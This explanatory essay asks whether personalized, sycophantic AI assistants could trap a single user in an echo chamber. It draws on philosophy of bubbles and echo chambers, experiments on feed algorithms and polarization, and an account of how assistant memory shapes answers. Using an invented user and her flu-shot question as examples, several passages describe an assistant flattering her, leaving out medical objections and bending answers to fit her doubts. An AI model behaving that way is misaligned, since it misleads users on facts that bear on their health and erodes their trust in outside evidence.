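# Personalized AI assistants and single-user echo chambers: how they could form and what outsiders could detect

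## Bubbles that omit voices and echo chambers that discredit them

A personalized AI assistant is a chatbot that fits its answers to what it has stored or inferred about its user. It runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next after the text it has received. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), a study of ChatGPT's answers to users with different politics, explains that the wording of a prompt shifts the probabilities of the next words, and that a company can also add its own profile of the user. Sycophancy is agreement or flattery that the facts do not warrant. An assistant that is both personalized and sycophantic could shield its user from evidence against what they already think.

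In an invented case, Marta asks an assistant about an all-meat diet most evenings for several months. In April she wants recipes and asks whether the tiredness passes. The answers draw on enthusiasts, partly because of her questions and partly because the system has stored a note that she likes the diet. They don't mention any cardiologist's objections. If they did, she would probably be startled and read them. By October she is asking why doctors oppose the diet, and she has come to believe that nutrition researchers take money from grain companies. When her own doctor shows her a trial with bad results, she asks who paid for it and concludes that the doctor is either corrupt or has been fooled. Her opinion of the diet is the same as in April, but a leaflet of medical objections that could have changed her mind then now makes her more certain.

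By October, Marta is in a state of epistemic closure, meaning that her beliefs no longer respond to outside evidence that contradicts them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with more than one voice, warns that chatbots tend to validate their users, and that beliefs can then become harder to change with contrary evidence. Can closure form around a single user, without a group of fellow believers to sustain it? If it did, could anyone outside the conversation detect it, whether the company that runs the assistant, a researcher, a regulator or Marta's sister?

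The phrase "epistemic closure" has an older, unrelated use in philosophy. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it roughly as the principle that if you know one thing, and believe a second because the first implies it, you also know the second. For example, someone who knows that twelve colleagues are in the room, and infers that there are more than ten, also knows that there are more than ten. Philosophers disagree about whether the principle always holds.

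Marta's kind of closure is closer to the "epistemic closure" that Julian Sanchez, a libertarian writer at the Cato Institute, described in American conservative media in 2010. After the *New York Times* covered the debate, philosophers wrote in to complain about the term, as Cohen reported in *More From the Frontlines of the Epistemic Closure Debate* (2010). In *A Coda on Closure*, Sanchez (2010) admitted that he had probably borrowed it unconsciously from his undergraduate philosophy. He meant a media system large enough to be self-contained, together with ordinary confirmation bias and a blanket reason to suspect everything from outside. He insisted that closure in this sense was "above all a collective or systemic property" and not a name for closed-minded individuals. His account therefore cannot simply be applied to Marta, because it describes what many outlets do together and she has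 only one assistant.

### Bubbles and missing coverage

Marta's April and October differ in a way that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen described in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). An epistemic bubble is a structure of information sources that leaves out relevant voices, whether or not anyone intended it. It can have gaps in coverage even if every source is good. Nguyen imagines a social network made up entirely of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. Through them he would hear all about new opera and ballet, but without any of them misleading him, he might miss developments in rap or the fact that his country was sliding into fascism.

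Bubbles grow partly from people's own habits. We choose friends because we like them, then rely on them for news, though we didn't choose them for that purpose. State censors, search-ranking software and other agents also alter what information reaches us. Nguyen finds the software especially troubling because its workings are hidden, and readers who don't know how a filter sorts information cannot correct for it.

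Before this distinction, most discussion was about filtering alone. From 2001 onward, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worried about the "Daily Me", a news service tailored to one reader, which the technologist Nicholas Negroponte had earlier described with enthusiasm. In an interview published by Harvard Law School, Sunstein says that free choice can lead people to sort themselves into "echo chambers or information cocoons", and he uses the two terms for much the same thing. He feared for democracy because like-minded people who deliberate together tend to finish with a more extreme version of the view they started from.

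In *The Filter Bubble*, the internet activist Eli Pariser (2011) shifted attention from what readers choose to what software selects for them. A filter bubble is an epistemic bubble produced by technology that selects content for a user. Pariser thought it differed from a partisan newspaper because each user is alone in it, cannot see it, and never chose to enter it. His best-known evidence was an anecdote about two friends, similar in background and politics, who searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got news of the spill, and the other got investment information.

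The anecdote has not held up well as a guide to search engines. Bruns (2019), in *It's Not the Technology, Stupid*, reviewed studies that used invented profiles, paid volunteers and data from thousands of ordinary users. In all of them, people who typed the same terms got very similar results. One German study found identical results, in identical order, in 5 to 10 percent of cases. Bruns concluded that the fear of bubbles was largely a moral panic, and he fairly complained that neither Sunstein nor Pariser had given a clear definition. But the studies concerned search engines, which rank existing pages. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which on the whole favors personalization, concedes that a personalized model analyzes and synthesizes content as well as finding it. Pariser's description may fit Marta better than it fit people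 using Google, because if her assistant leaves out an objection, there may be no list of links below the answer where she could come across it.

### Bootstrapped corroboration

Poor coverage also makes people overconfident. Agreement from others is ordinarily a good reason for more confidence, and people in a bubble encounter a lot of it. Nguyen calls the resulting error bootstrapped corroboration. His first illustration, taken from Wittgenstein, is a man who reads a headline and then grows more certain with each additional copy of the same newspaper he picks up. Similarly, if a hundred followers of an imaginary Guru Jane repeat whatever she tells them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond her own word.

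Agreement can be weak evidence even when no one has copied anyone else. Nguyen imagines that he believes in the Paleo diet and chooses a circle of trusted peers because they believe in it too. Even if each of them reached that view independently, their agreement gives him almost no evidence for it, because any group chosen this way would agree.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that Marta starts out 50 percent confident that her diet is healthy. A friend with no stake in the matter would agree with her 80 percent of the time if it is healthy and 30 percent of the time if it isn't, so his agreement should raise her confidence to about 73 percent. A friend she chose because he eats the same way would agree in either case, so his agreement should leave her at 50 percent. Bootstrapping is the mistake of treating the chosen friend's agreement like the disinterested friend's. An assistant whose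 answers follow the user's known opinions is similar to the chosen friend, and asking it on ten evenings does not give the user ten independent opinions.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has defended bubbles against part of this charge. According to Napolitano's *Echo Chambers*, a survey for a companion to epistemology, Lackey holds that people seldom pass on a claim unthinkingly. They have views about which sources to trust, watch for signs that the claim is wrong, and take responsibility for repeating it, so their agreement can add some support. Lackey adds that a narrow set of well-chosen sources may serve a busy person better than a broad one. Nguyen similarly grants that agreement among scientists who accept climate change counts, even though most have not analyzed the data themselves, because they had good reasons for trusting the specialists. These points do not resolve the problem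 with the Paleo circle, which comes from how its members were picked and would remain even if they were all careful thinkers.

### Echo chambers and the gap in trust

The account of how echo chambers discredit outside voices goes back to Jamieson and Cappella, two communication scholars whose 2008 book *Echo Chamber* examined Rush Limbaugh's radio program, Fox News and other conservative outlets. Limbaugh attacked the "mainstream media" as a whole, gave his audience its own vocabulary, and explained each opposing view in a way that also discredited the people who held it. His listeners were not in a bubble, because conservative audiences still encountered content from the other side. But as MediaWell's *Contexts of Misinformation* summarizes the finding, they had absorbed enough commentary from their own side to insulate them from that content's influence.

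Nguyen sharpened this into a definition. An echo chamber is a community with a large gap in trust between members and non-members. Outsiders carry a demerit: members regard them as unreliable, malicious or dishonest, and do so before hearing them. Insiders, meanwhile, receive unusually high trust. And belonging depends on sharing certain core beliefs, some of which support the gap. Marta's belief about grain money would qualify as one of these. It is a claim about the world, and also a reason to ignore anyone who denies it. (An earlier paper of his dealt with "personal" echo chambers, which a well-meaning individual can build alone in fields where no test can tell a real expert from a false one.)

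Trust in insiders and distrust of outsiders reinforce each other. Members discount outsiders because trusted insiders warn against them, which leaves nothing to lower their trust in the insiders. Nguyen argues that in a healthy community, a steady supply of counterarguments limits how much anyone trusts a single person. That limit disappears when all outside sources are discredited.

Many echo chambers also turn disagreement into support. If a leader has told followers what critics will say, the critics confirm the prediction when they say it. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. Nguyen's real-world example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer, Edgar Welch, went in with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of his online forum decided that he was a paid actor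 and took the episode as further proof. They treated independent voices as if the same people secretly controlled them all, which is the reverse of the bootstrapping in the Paleo circle, where people count dependent voices as independent.

### What exposure to other views can do

In April, then, a leaflet would probably have been enough to break Marta's bubble. People in a bubble have no standing reason to dismiss outsiders, so they will consider the missing argument once they hear it. Nguyen thinks bubbles are so easy to break that he blames people who stay in them for laziness.

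In *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* (2024), Joey Pollock argues that this is too optimistic. Understanding a speaker takes a great deal of shared background. "There is milk in the fridge" may mean that there is enough for a latte, or that nobody has wiped up yesterday's spill. Housemates can usually tell which is meant, but strangers online often can't, and they have fewer chances to ask. A person who has heard only one side may therefore miss the point of the other side's argument, even without distrusting it. On this view, Marta might have needed someone to talk her through the trial. Pollock offers the argument as a friendly amendment, and it preserves the contrast with echo chambers.

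In October the obstacle is distrust, and more evidence does not remove it, because evidence mostly reaches people through other people. Nguyen points out that his belief in climate change rests on science journalists, who trust the institutions that certify climatologists, who in turn rely on statisticians and programmers. If that trust breaks, the data cannot reach him. Sunstein's remedies, such as public news sites with diverse coverage, would then do nothing, and could even do harm if members of the echo chamber have learned to expect the criticism and to read it as confirmation.

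For the same reason, checking which sources people visit, a common test, can miss an echo chamber. James Nelson and James Webster found that liberals and conservatives visited the same news sites for comparable amounts of time, and took this as evidence against both bubbles and echo chambers. Nguyen replies that it is evidence only against bubbles. Sanchez had noticed in 2010 that frequent visitors to partisan sites were more likely than others to visit opposing sites too, but read them the way one reads North Korea's state news agency. A record showing that Marta opened the trial report in October would look like evidence that she gets balanced information.

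The philosophical case includes little evidence of how often exposure actually backfires. It relies on the talk-radio research and a few striking stories, and Nguyen himself complains that empirical researchers had largely neglected echo chambers. His one example of escape is also an anecdote, about Derek Black, who was groomed from childhood as a neo-Nazi leader. Almost everyone at college shunned Black, but Matthew Stevenson, a Jewish student, invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black then spent years rebuilding his worldview. If this case generalizes, Marta's sister has a better chance of persuading her than the leaflet does.

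### Whether a gap in trust is a fault

Several philosophers argue that it is not irrational to trust one's own side more. In Regina Rini's version, as Napolitano describes it, if someone agrees with me on many questions of value, then in my view they are often right, which gives me reason to believe them on other matters. Nguyen partly agrees, noting that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany was right to distrust most of the people around him, though his beliefs were structured much like those inside an echo chamber. A teenager raised in an echo chamber may check sources diligently and still go wrong, because every check relies on what the family taught first.

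Carey and Ventham (2025), in *There is no fresh air*, take the objection further and argue that the existing definitions, including Nguyen's, fit almost any group a person could belong to, and that people with limited time and knowledge need such groups to get by. If they are right, a gap in trust around Marta does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong, because she ought to trust some sources far more than others. The problem by October was that no evidence about the diet, however good, could reach her any longer. This outcome, closure, needs its own name because a bubble or an echo chamber may or may not produce it.

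Writers on AI assistants seldom distinguish bubbles from echo chambers. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how people and chatbots shift each other's opinions, warns of "personalized echo chambers" in which people receive only reinforcing feedback and no opposing views. Nguyen would call that a bubble. The same is true of the "digital echo chamber" in *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, where a user with an inflated self-image keeps returning for praise but hasn't learned to distrust outsiders. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) comes closer to describing Marta's situation in October. It discusses "epistemic drift", a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality, and lists among its possible forms trusting the chatbot over outside sources and coming to find mainstream knowledge irrelevant. Someone reading Marta's April conversations could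 notice that the cardiologist is missing, but her distrust in October shows most clearly in how she treats her doctor in person, which the assistant does not record.

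## What experiments on recommendation feeds found about polarization

Social media companies have for years personalized their feeds, the streams of posts that users scroll through, and researchers have run large experiments on how this affects people's politics. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, software chooses and orders the posts, largely by predicting which ones the user will click on, like or keep watching, and it can include posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If hearing mostly from one side hardens people's views, these experiments had a good chance of detecting it.

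Most of these experiments measured polarization, which can mean that opinions on an issue, such as gun control, move toward the extremes. It can also mean hostility toward the other party and its supporters, which is called affective polarization. Researchers often measure this hostility with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Epistemic closure is different from both, since someone can dislike the other party intensely and still change their mind when its supporters produce good evidence.

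### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The most informative of these experiments took place in the summer of 2023 on X, formerly Twitter, where users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stick to it for about seven weeks. They worked without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

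About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the random assignment created two experiments. Comparing people who switched feeds with those who stayed gives the effect of turning the algorithm on for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of turning it off for the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

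Turning it on made people's opinions more conservative. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

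Turning the algorithm off had almost no effect. On Zelensky, for example, the difference was 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. This half of the experiment had three times as many people as the other, so an effect as large as the one from turning it on would have been easier to detect. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

Opinions moved in the same direction as the posts. Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see in each feed, and a language model labeled them. Conservative posts made up 17 percent of the algorithmic feed and 15 percent of the chronological one. The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organizations wrote 27 percent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11 percent in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists was about 22 percent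 in the chronological feed and 27 percent in the algorithmic one.

This only partly fits Pariser's description of a filter bubble. The algorithm showed people on both sides more activists from their own camp, but it also raised the conservative share of Democrats' political posts to 9.3 percent, from 5.4 percent in the chronological feed. Democrats' views barely moved, and the overall effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The experiment therefore partly measured the slant of X's algorithm in 2023, and a platform with a different slant might shift users' views in the other direction or not at all.

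### Why turning it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Suppose a man switches to the algorithmic feed and sees a post by a conservative activist he has never heard of. He likes it and follows the activist. If he later goes back to the chronological feed, he will still see the activist's posts, because that feed shows posts from everyone he follows, including accounts he found through the algorithm.

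Gauthier and colleagues collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic one ended up following at least one conservative account, against 8.0 percent of those who stayed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feed of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have contained about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on whom people followed.

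The explanation is plausible but not established. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the new accounts from the simpler possibility that people who change their minds tend not to change back. People who choose a chronological feed are somewhat older and better educated than other users, and more of them use X for hard news. The results held after adjusting for these differences, but Gauthier and colleagues concede that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might still matter.

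The accounts people follow can also change their political views. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube for about five months. The strongest encouragement was a series of quizzes about the creators, with $20 for correct answers. People who took the quizzes moved about 0.1 standard deviations to the left on policy, compared with people who got the same incentives to follow non-political creators. Because participants were paid for correct answers, the experiment tested the effect of sustained attention, and people may give less attention to accounts they ordinarily follow.

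### The Meta and YouTube experiments

The X results help explain why a series of earlier experiments found no effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics alter real feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users to chronological feeds. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the change had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Reducing the number of reshared posts also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

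A third Meta experiment came closest to testing what happens when a one-sided feed becomes more mixed. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how one-sided feeds were for all active adult US Facebook users. The median user got 50 percent of what they saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 15 percent from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three quarters from like-minded sources.

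In an experiment with 23,377 participants, the researchers then had Facebook rank like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months. Like-minded content fell from 54 to 36 percent of what this group saw. Content from the other side rose from 21 to 28 percent, and sources with no clear leaning filled the rest of the space. None of the eight main attitude measures changed detectably, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. People also partly counteracted the change by reacting more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

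Nyhan and colleagues noted two limits on what this rules out. For ethical reasons, they only reduced like-minded content, and they warned that increasing it might not have an equal and opposite effect. They also couldn't undo any effects that years of using Facebook had already had on their participants. Gauthier and colleagues' results, published three years later, suggest both warnings were justified.

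The worry about YouTube was instead that recommendations would lead viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of the site so that they could control the recommendations. Participants watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next from four suggestions. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for others the suggestions were split evenly between the two sides. Everyone could watch up to five videos, and the average session lasted 23 minutes.

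The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Conservatives who got them chose about 12 percentage points fewer liberal videos than conservatives who got the balanced ones. In one of the three experiments of this kind, some groups became slightly more conservative, by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other effects on policy attitudes were too small to detect. In a fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues showed people a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage. Series that grew more extreme had no different effect on opinions than series that stayed the same. The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total.

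### Changing the hostility instead of the side

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) suspected that earlier experiments were flawed because they moved posts up or down according to their political side, which affects thoughtful arguments and vicious ones alike. The researchers instead used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and similar attitudes. For seven days in the summer of 2024, they moved such posts down in some people's feeds and added about 11 more a day to other people's feeds, chosen to match each person's politics.

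Among the 1,256 participants, those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for reduced hostility could be as small as 0.15 degrees. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

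*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer experiment with similar results, tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. One moved up posts that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and moved down insults and outrage. Another inserted articles from 95 credible news organizations of varied politics. On average across the five rankings, the gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, or 0.03 standard deviations on the full polarization index. Participants' knowledge of the news did not improve.

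### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change | Duration | Effect on attitudes or feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm on | 7 weeks | Policy views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, hostility unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's algorithm off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content on Facebook | 3 months | None detected |
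| Liu and colleagues | More one-sided video recommendations | 23 minutes on average | Almost none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer or more hostile posts on X | 7 days | About 2 degrees warmer or colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings meant to benefit users and society | Up to 6 months | Gap in warmth 1.5 degrees smaller |

Longer experiments did not always find larger effects. Nyhan and colleagues detected no effect after three months on Facebook, while a week on X changed people's feelings. Liu and colleagues point out that 23 minutes is long for an experiment on persuasion. In their review of a decade of comparable studies, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those studies found effects. Still, 23 minutes is very little compared with how much someone sees by watching every evening.

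The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts were about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020, but close to half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded. The two teams labeled posts differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Changing the balance of sources on Facebook therefore mostly changes whose nonpolitical posts a user sees.

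Results also depend on what a study measures. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on Trump and Ukraine, which were in the news, but not in party loyalty, which people tend to keep for years. If they had asked only about partisanship and affective polarization, they would have reported another null result. Piccardi and colleagues did shift affective polarization, but their experiment targeted hostile posts directly. A researcher commenting on their work for Science Media Centre Spain thought this reconciled much of the mixed evidence, because experiments that only adjust ideological exposure often have little effect.

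Prior exposure is the most interesting explanation, and Gauthier and colleagues' results are the best evidence for it. Almost everyone in the Meta experiments had used an algorithmic feed for years. If the algorithm's main effects came early and then lasted, removing it in 2020 would show no effect. But prior exposure can't be the whole explanation, because Piccardi and colleagues also studied established users and found that reducing hostile posts had an effect. Perhaps feelings toward the other party depend on what someone has read recently, while opinions about Ukraine, once formed, persist without further posts. None of these experiments tested that directly.

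### Exposure, trust and what a null result means

The feed experiments go further than the studies of website visits that Nguyen criticized for leaving out trust, because they changed what people were shown and then checked whether their opinions shifted in response.

This is a good test for bubbles. If Facebook users held their views only because they had never heard the other side, hearing more from it should have changed those views at least a little. It is a much weaker test for echo chambers, because a null result has two plausible explanations. People whom Facebook hardly influences would keep their opinions when their feeds changed, and so would people in an echo chamber, because they would dismiss the new posts. Nyhan and colleagues found that participants reacted less often to posts from the other side when they saw more of them, but boredom could explain this as easily as distrust.

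Telling the two apart requires asking people whom they trust. Liu and colleagues asked about trust in the media because earlier research had linked one-sided viewing to distrust of the news in general. They found that slanted recommendations had almost no effect on it. This is evidence against the idea that such recommendations quickly lead people to reject outsiders. It has little bearing on slow change, because participants watched five videos in one session, while Limbaugh's listeners heard his commentary for years.

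The other experiments mostly leave out trust. It is not one of the eight main attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues measured, nor is it among the outcomes that Gauthier and colleagues, Piccardi and colleagues or Stray and colleagues describe. Chmel and colleagues asked people how trustworthy they found the creators they followed, and persuasion seemed strongest among those who trusted them most. This is trust in insiders, though, and an echo chamber also involves distrust of outsiders.

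Piccardi and colleagues came closest to studying how outsiders lose credibility. Many of the posts they added or removed disparaged the other party, and people who saw more of these posts became colder toward it. But people can feel cold toward someone and still trust what they say, as when a patient finds a surgeon unpleasant but believes her diagnosis.

The experiments also don't show how often contact with the other side backfires. Piccardi and colleagues note that large field experiments designed to reduce polarization, for example by showing people more from the other party, have found both decreases and increases. Distrust would produce an increase, but so would ordinary irritation. A better test would give people the same argument from a trusted source and from an outside one, before and after months of using a particular feed. If the feed were building an echo chamber, the argument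 would become less persuasive from the outside source but stay as persuasive from the trusted one.

### How outsiders observed the feeds

Personalized feeds are hard to study because each user sees a different one, and only the company can see them all. The Meta researchers worked with the company, so they could describe the feeds of all its US adult users. The academics kept control of the analysis, and Meta could not block publication, but the work required Meta's agreement. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies and found that controlled experiments are hard to set up for this reason. Companies routinely run such experiments on their own users but seldom share the results.

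Browser extensions let researchers study feeds without the platform's permission. The simplest kind only records posts. Gauthier and colleagues' extension saved them to a file on the participant's computer, and the participant then chose whether to upload the file. The extension also showed that 89 percent of those who ran it were using the feed they had been told to use. Piccardi and colleagues' extension could change the feed as well. When a participant opened X, it intercepted the incoming posts, sent them to a server for scoring and displayed them in a new order within about three seconds.

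Extensions work in a desktop browser, so they miss what people see in phone apps, which Stray and colleagues give as one reason the effects they found were small. Extensions also depend on volunteers, who are expensive to recruit. Stray's team had budgeted $20 for each person who installed the extension, but reported in *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* that advertising was costing them $50 to $90. A little over half of the 17,095 people who installed it kept it for a week and completed a survey.

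Lists of followed accounts are easier to collect, because on X they are public and a researcher needs only the person's username. They show what someone has chosen to see, but not what the algorithm displayed or whether the person read it.

Researchers can study recommendations without volunteers by programming automated accounts to behave like a certain type of user and recording what the platform recommends to them. According to Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues audited YouTube with 100,000 of these accounts and concluded that the site directed right-wing users to extreme content, although the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed the recommendations. In another study, the accounts first copied the viewing histories of real people and then followed YouTube's suggestions. Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of that study, said that people who followed the algorithm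 at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do (Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*). Automated accounts can show what a platform recommends to a given type of user, but not how the recommendations affect people, because the accounts have no beliefs.

### What to expect of personalization in general

Judging by these experiments, a service that starts to personalize what people see will probably change their behavior more than their opinions. If opinions shift, the average change will be small, and its direction will depend on what the system favors, which may differ from what the user already thinks. Opinions on issues that are new or in the news look easier to influence than long-standing loyalties.

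An off switch may also be a weak remedy, because by the time people use it, they may have adopted the system's selections, as the X users did when they followed new accounts. For the same reason, an experiment that removes personalization from people who have used it for years can easily miss an effect that happened at the start, so people who have not yet used it are more useful participants.

All of these results are averages, so a shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in twenty moved enormously, by 2.4 standard deviations, and nobody else moved at all. Nyhan and colleagues looked for especially susceptible groups in 272 comparisons and found none, but they sorted people by things like ideology, digital literacy and how one-sided their feeds were, not by whether they had already stopped believing anyone outside their own circle. Liu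 and colleagues say they can't rule out a small, highly susceptible group, and they doubt that researchers could recruit enough people to find one.

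## How an assistant adapts to one user

A social media feed ranks posts that other people wrote, so a researcher who records two feeds can list the posts that appear in only one. An assistant writes a new answer each time, and information about the user can affect any word of it. Suppose that in September, a month before she dismisses her doctor's trial, Marta asks her assistant, "Should I bother with a flu shot this year?"

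### Four routes into the answer

Some of the information comes from the current conversation. The model receives everything Marta and the assistant have written since the chat began, even if she has switched off every memory feature. The wording of her question already hints at her opinion, because someone who asks whether to "bother" probably has doubts.

Saved memory entries are short notes, such as "User eats an all-meat diet", that carry information from one conversation to the next. The software adds them to the text the model receives before it starts writing. ChatGPT has had them since April 2024. At first it saved them mainly when it received a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 account of its memory systems, acknowledges that this could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

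Assistants can also draw on past chats, either by searching them or by summarizing them in advance. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the search method, in which a user asks the company's assistant, Claude, to find something from an earlier conversation. ChatGPT relies more on summaries. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" has compiled what seems useful from users' chat histories, and in 2026 the company made a much stronger version the basis of ChatGPT's memory. The process also updates the summary, so that after a trip "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore". Marta's diet could enter such a summary without her asking ChatGPT to remember it.

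The last route is training on user ratings. People can mark an answer as good or bad, and a company can train its next model to write more answers like the ones they liked. It could do this separately for each user, but ratings from many people usually shape one shared model, so this route adapts the assistant to users in general more than to Marta. It still matters to her, because people like agreement. CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use those models again. An assistant trained on such ratings could flatter Marta on her first day, before it had stored anything about her.

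### The formula for a personalized model

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) describe personalization by adding one term to the usual formula for a language model. An ordinary model gives each possible next word the probability `p(w_t | w_<t)`. For a personalized model this becomes:

`p(w_t | w_<t, U)`

Here `p` is a probability between 0 and 1, and `w_t` is the word at position `t` in the text, so `w_5` is the fifth word. All the words before that position are `w_<t`. The vertical bar means "given", and `U` is the user, which in practice means whatever information the system has about her. (Real models work with tokens, which are often fragments of words, but the principle is the same.)

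Suppose the model has begun its answer to Marta with "For a healthy adult, the flu shot is". Without any information about her, it might give "recommended" a probability of 0.6 and "optional" 0.1 (the numbers are invented). With her notes included, these might become 0.4 and 0.3. The software then picks a word at random according to the probabilities and adds it to `w_<t` for the next step. A sentence about personal choice is likely to follow if it picks "optional", while "recommended" makes it more likely that the next sentence will give reasons for the recommendation.

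Memory can make a particular sentence much more likely while changing the probability of each word only slightly, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the notes in memory make each word of a twenty-word sentence 10 percent more likely, the sentence becomes 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7, times as likely.

The formula doesn't specify how `U` reaches the model. The current conversation, saved notes and past chats are all given to the model as text before the answer, so they are part of `w_<t`, and Marta uses the same model as everyone else. Kirk and colleagues point out that models can now take in enough text at once for a company to include a whole user profile. Training on ratings, by contrast, changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine `p`, and Marta has no way to undo that change as she could by deleting a saved note.

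Kirk and colleagues distinguish between what users tell a system on purpose, for example by rating answers, and what it infers from how they write. They expect inference to bring more profiling and loss of privacy, and ratings to do more to reinforce users' existing choices of information. They don't assume in either case that users would endorse a personalized answer on reflection.

### The same question with and without memory

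Suppose the assistant has saved three notes about Marta, none of which mentions vaccines: she eats an all-meat diet and feels well on it, she finds official nutrition advice unconvincing, and she likes short answers.

Without the notes, the assistant might write that health agencies recommend a yearly flu shot for most adults. It might add that the shot lowers the risk of serious illness, works better in some years than others, and commonly causes a sore arm but rarely a severe reaction. With the notes, the answer would probably be shorter. The assistant might cut the agencies' recommendation first, since Marta seems not to care what officials advise, and open with how the shot's effectiveness varies from year to year. It could present the shot as a personal decision with pros and cons rather than a recommendation with reasons. It could also adopt a warmer tone, perhaps remarking that she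 clearly pays attention to her health.

Every sentence in the second answer could be true, but the assistant would have applied Marta's doubt about nutrition advice to a medical question on which she had expressed no firm view, and she would have no reason to notice.

The same notes could also lead to a better answer. An assistant might infer that an agency's authority won't persuade Marta and describe the results of vaccine trials instead. Which of these happens depends on how the company trained the model to use the notes. Some notes should change the answer regardless. If Marta were 67 or had asthma, for example, a good doctor would take that into account.

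The purpose of memory is often to leave things out. OpenAI illustrates its system with a user planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, ChatGPT suggests a standard tour of Chinatown, Little India and the bay. With memory, it plans the trip around wildlife photography and strong air conditioning, and advises against a packed day of famous sights. This is a clear improvement because what makes a good holiday depends on the traveler's tastes, unlike a factual question such as whether a vaccine works.

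OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows preferences and keeps its information current. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, the score for following preferences rose from 55.3 percent in 2025 to 71.3 percent in 2026, and the score for recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent. A model could do well on all three and still leave out an important fact about vaccines. Researchers have separately measured increases in sycophancy when memory is on.

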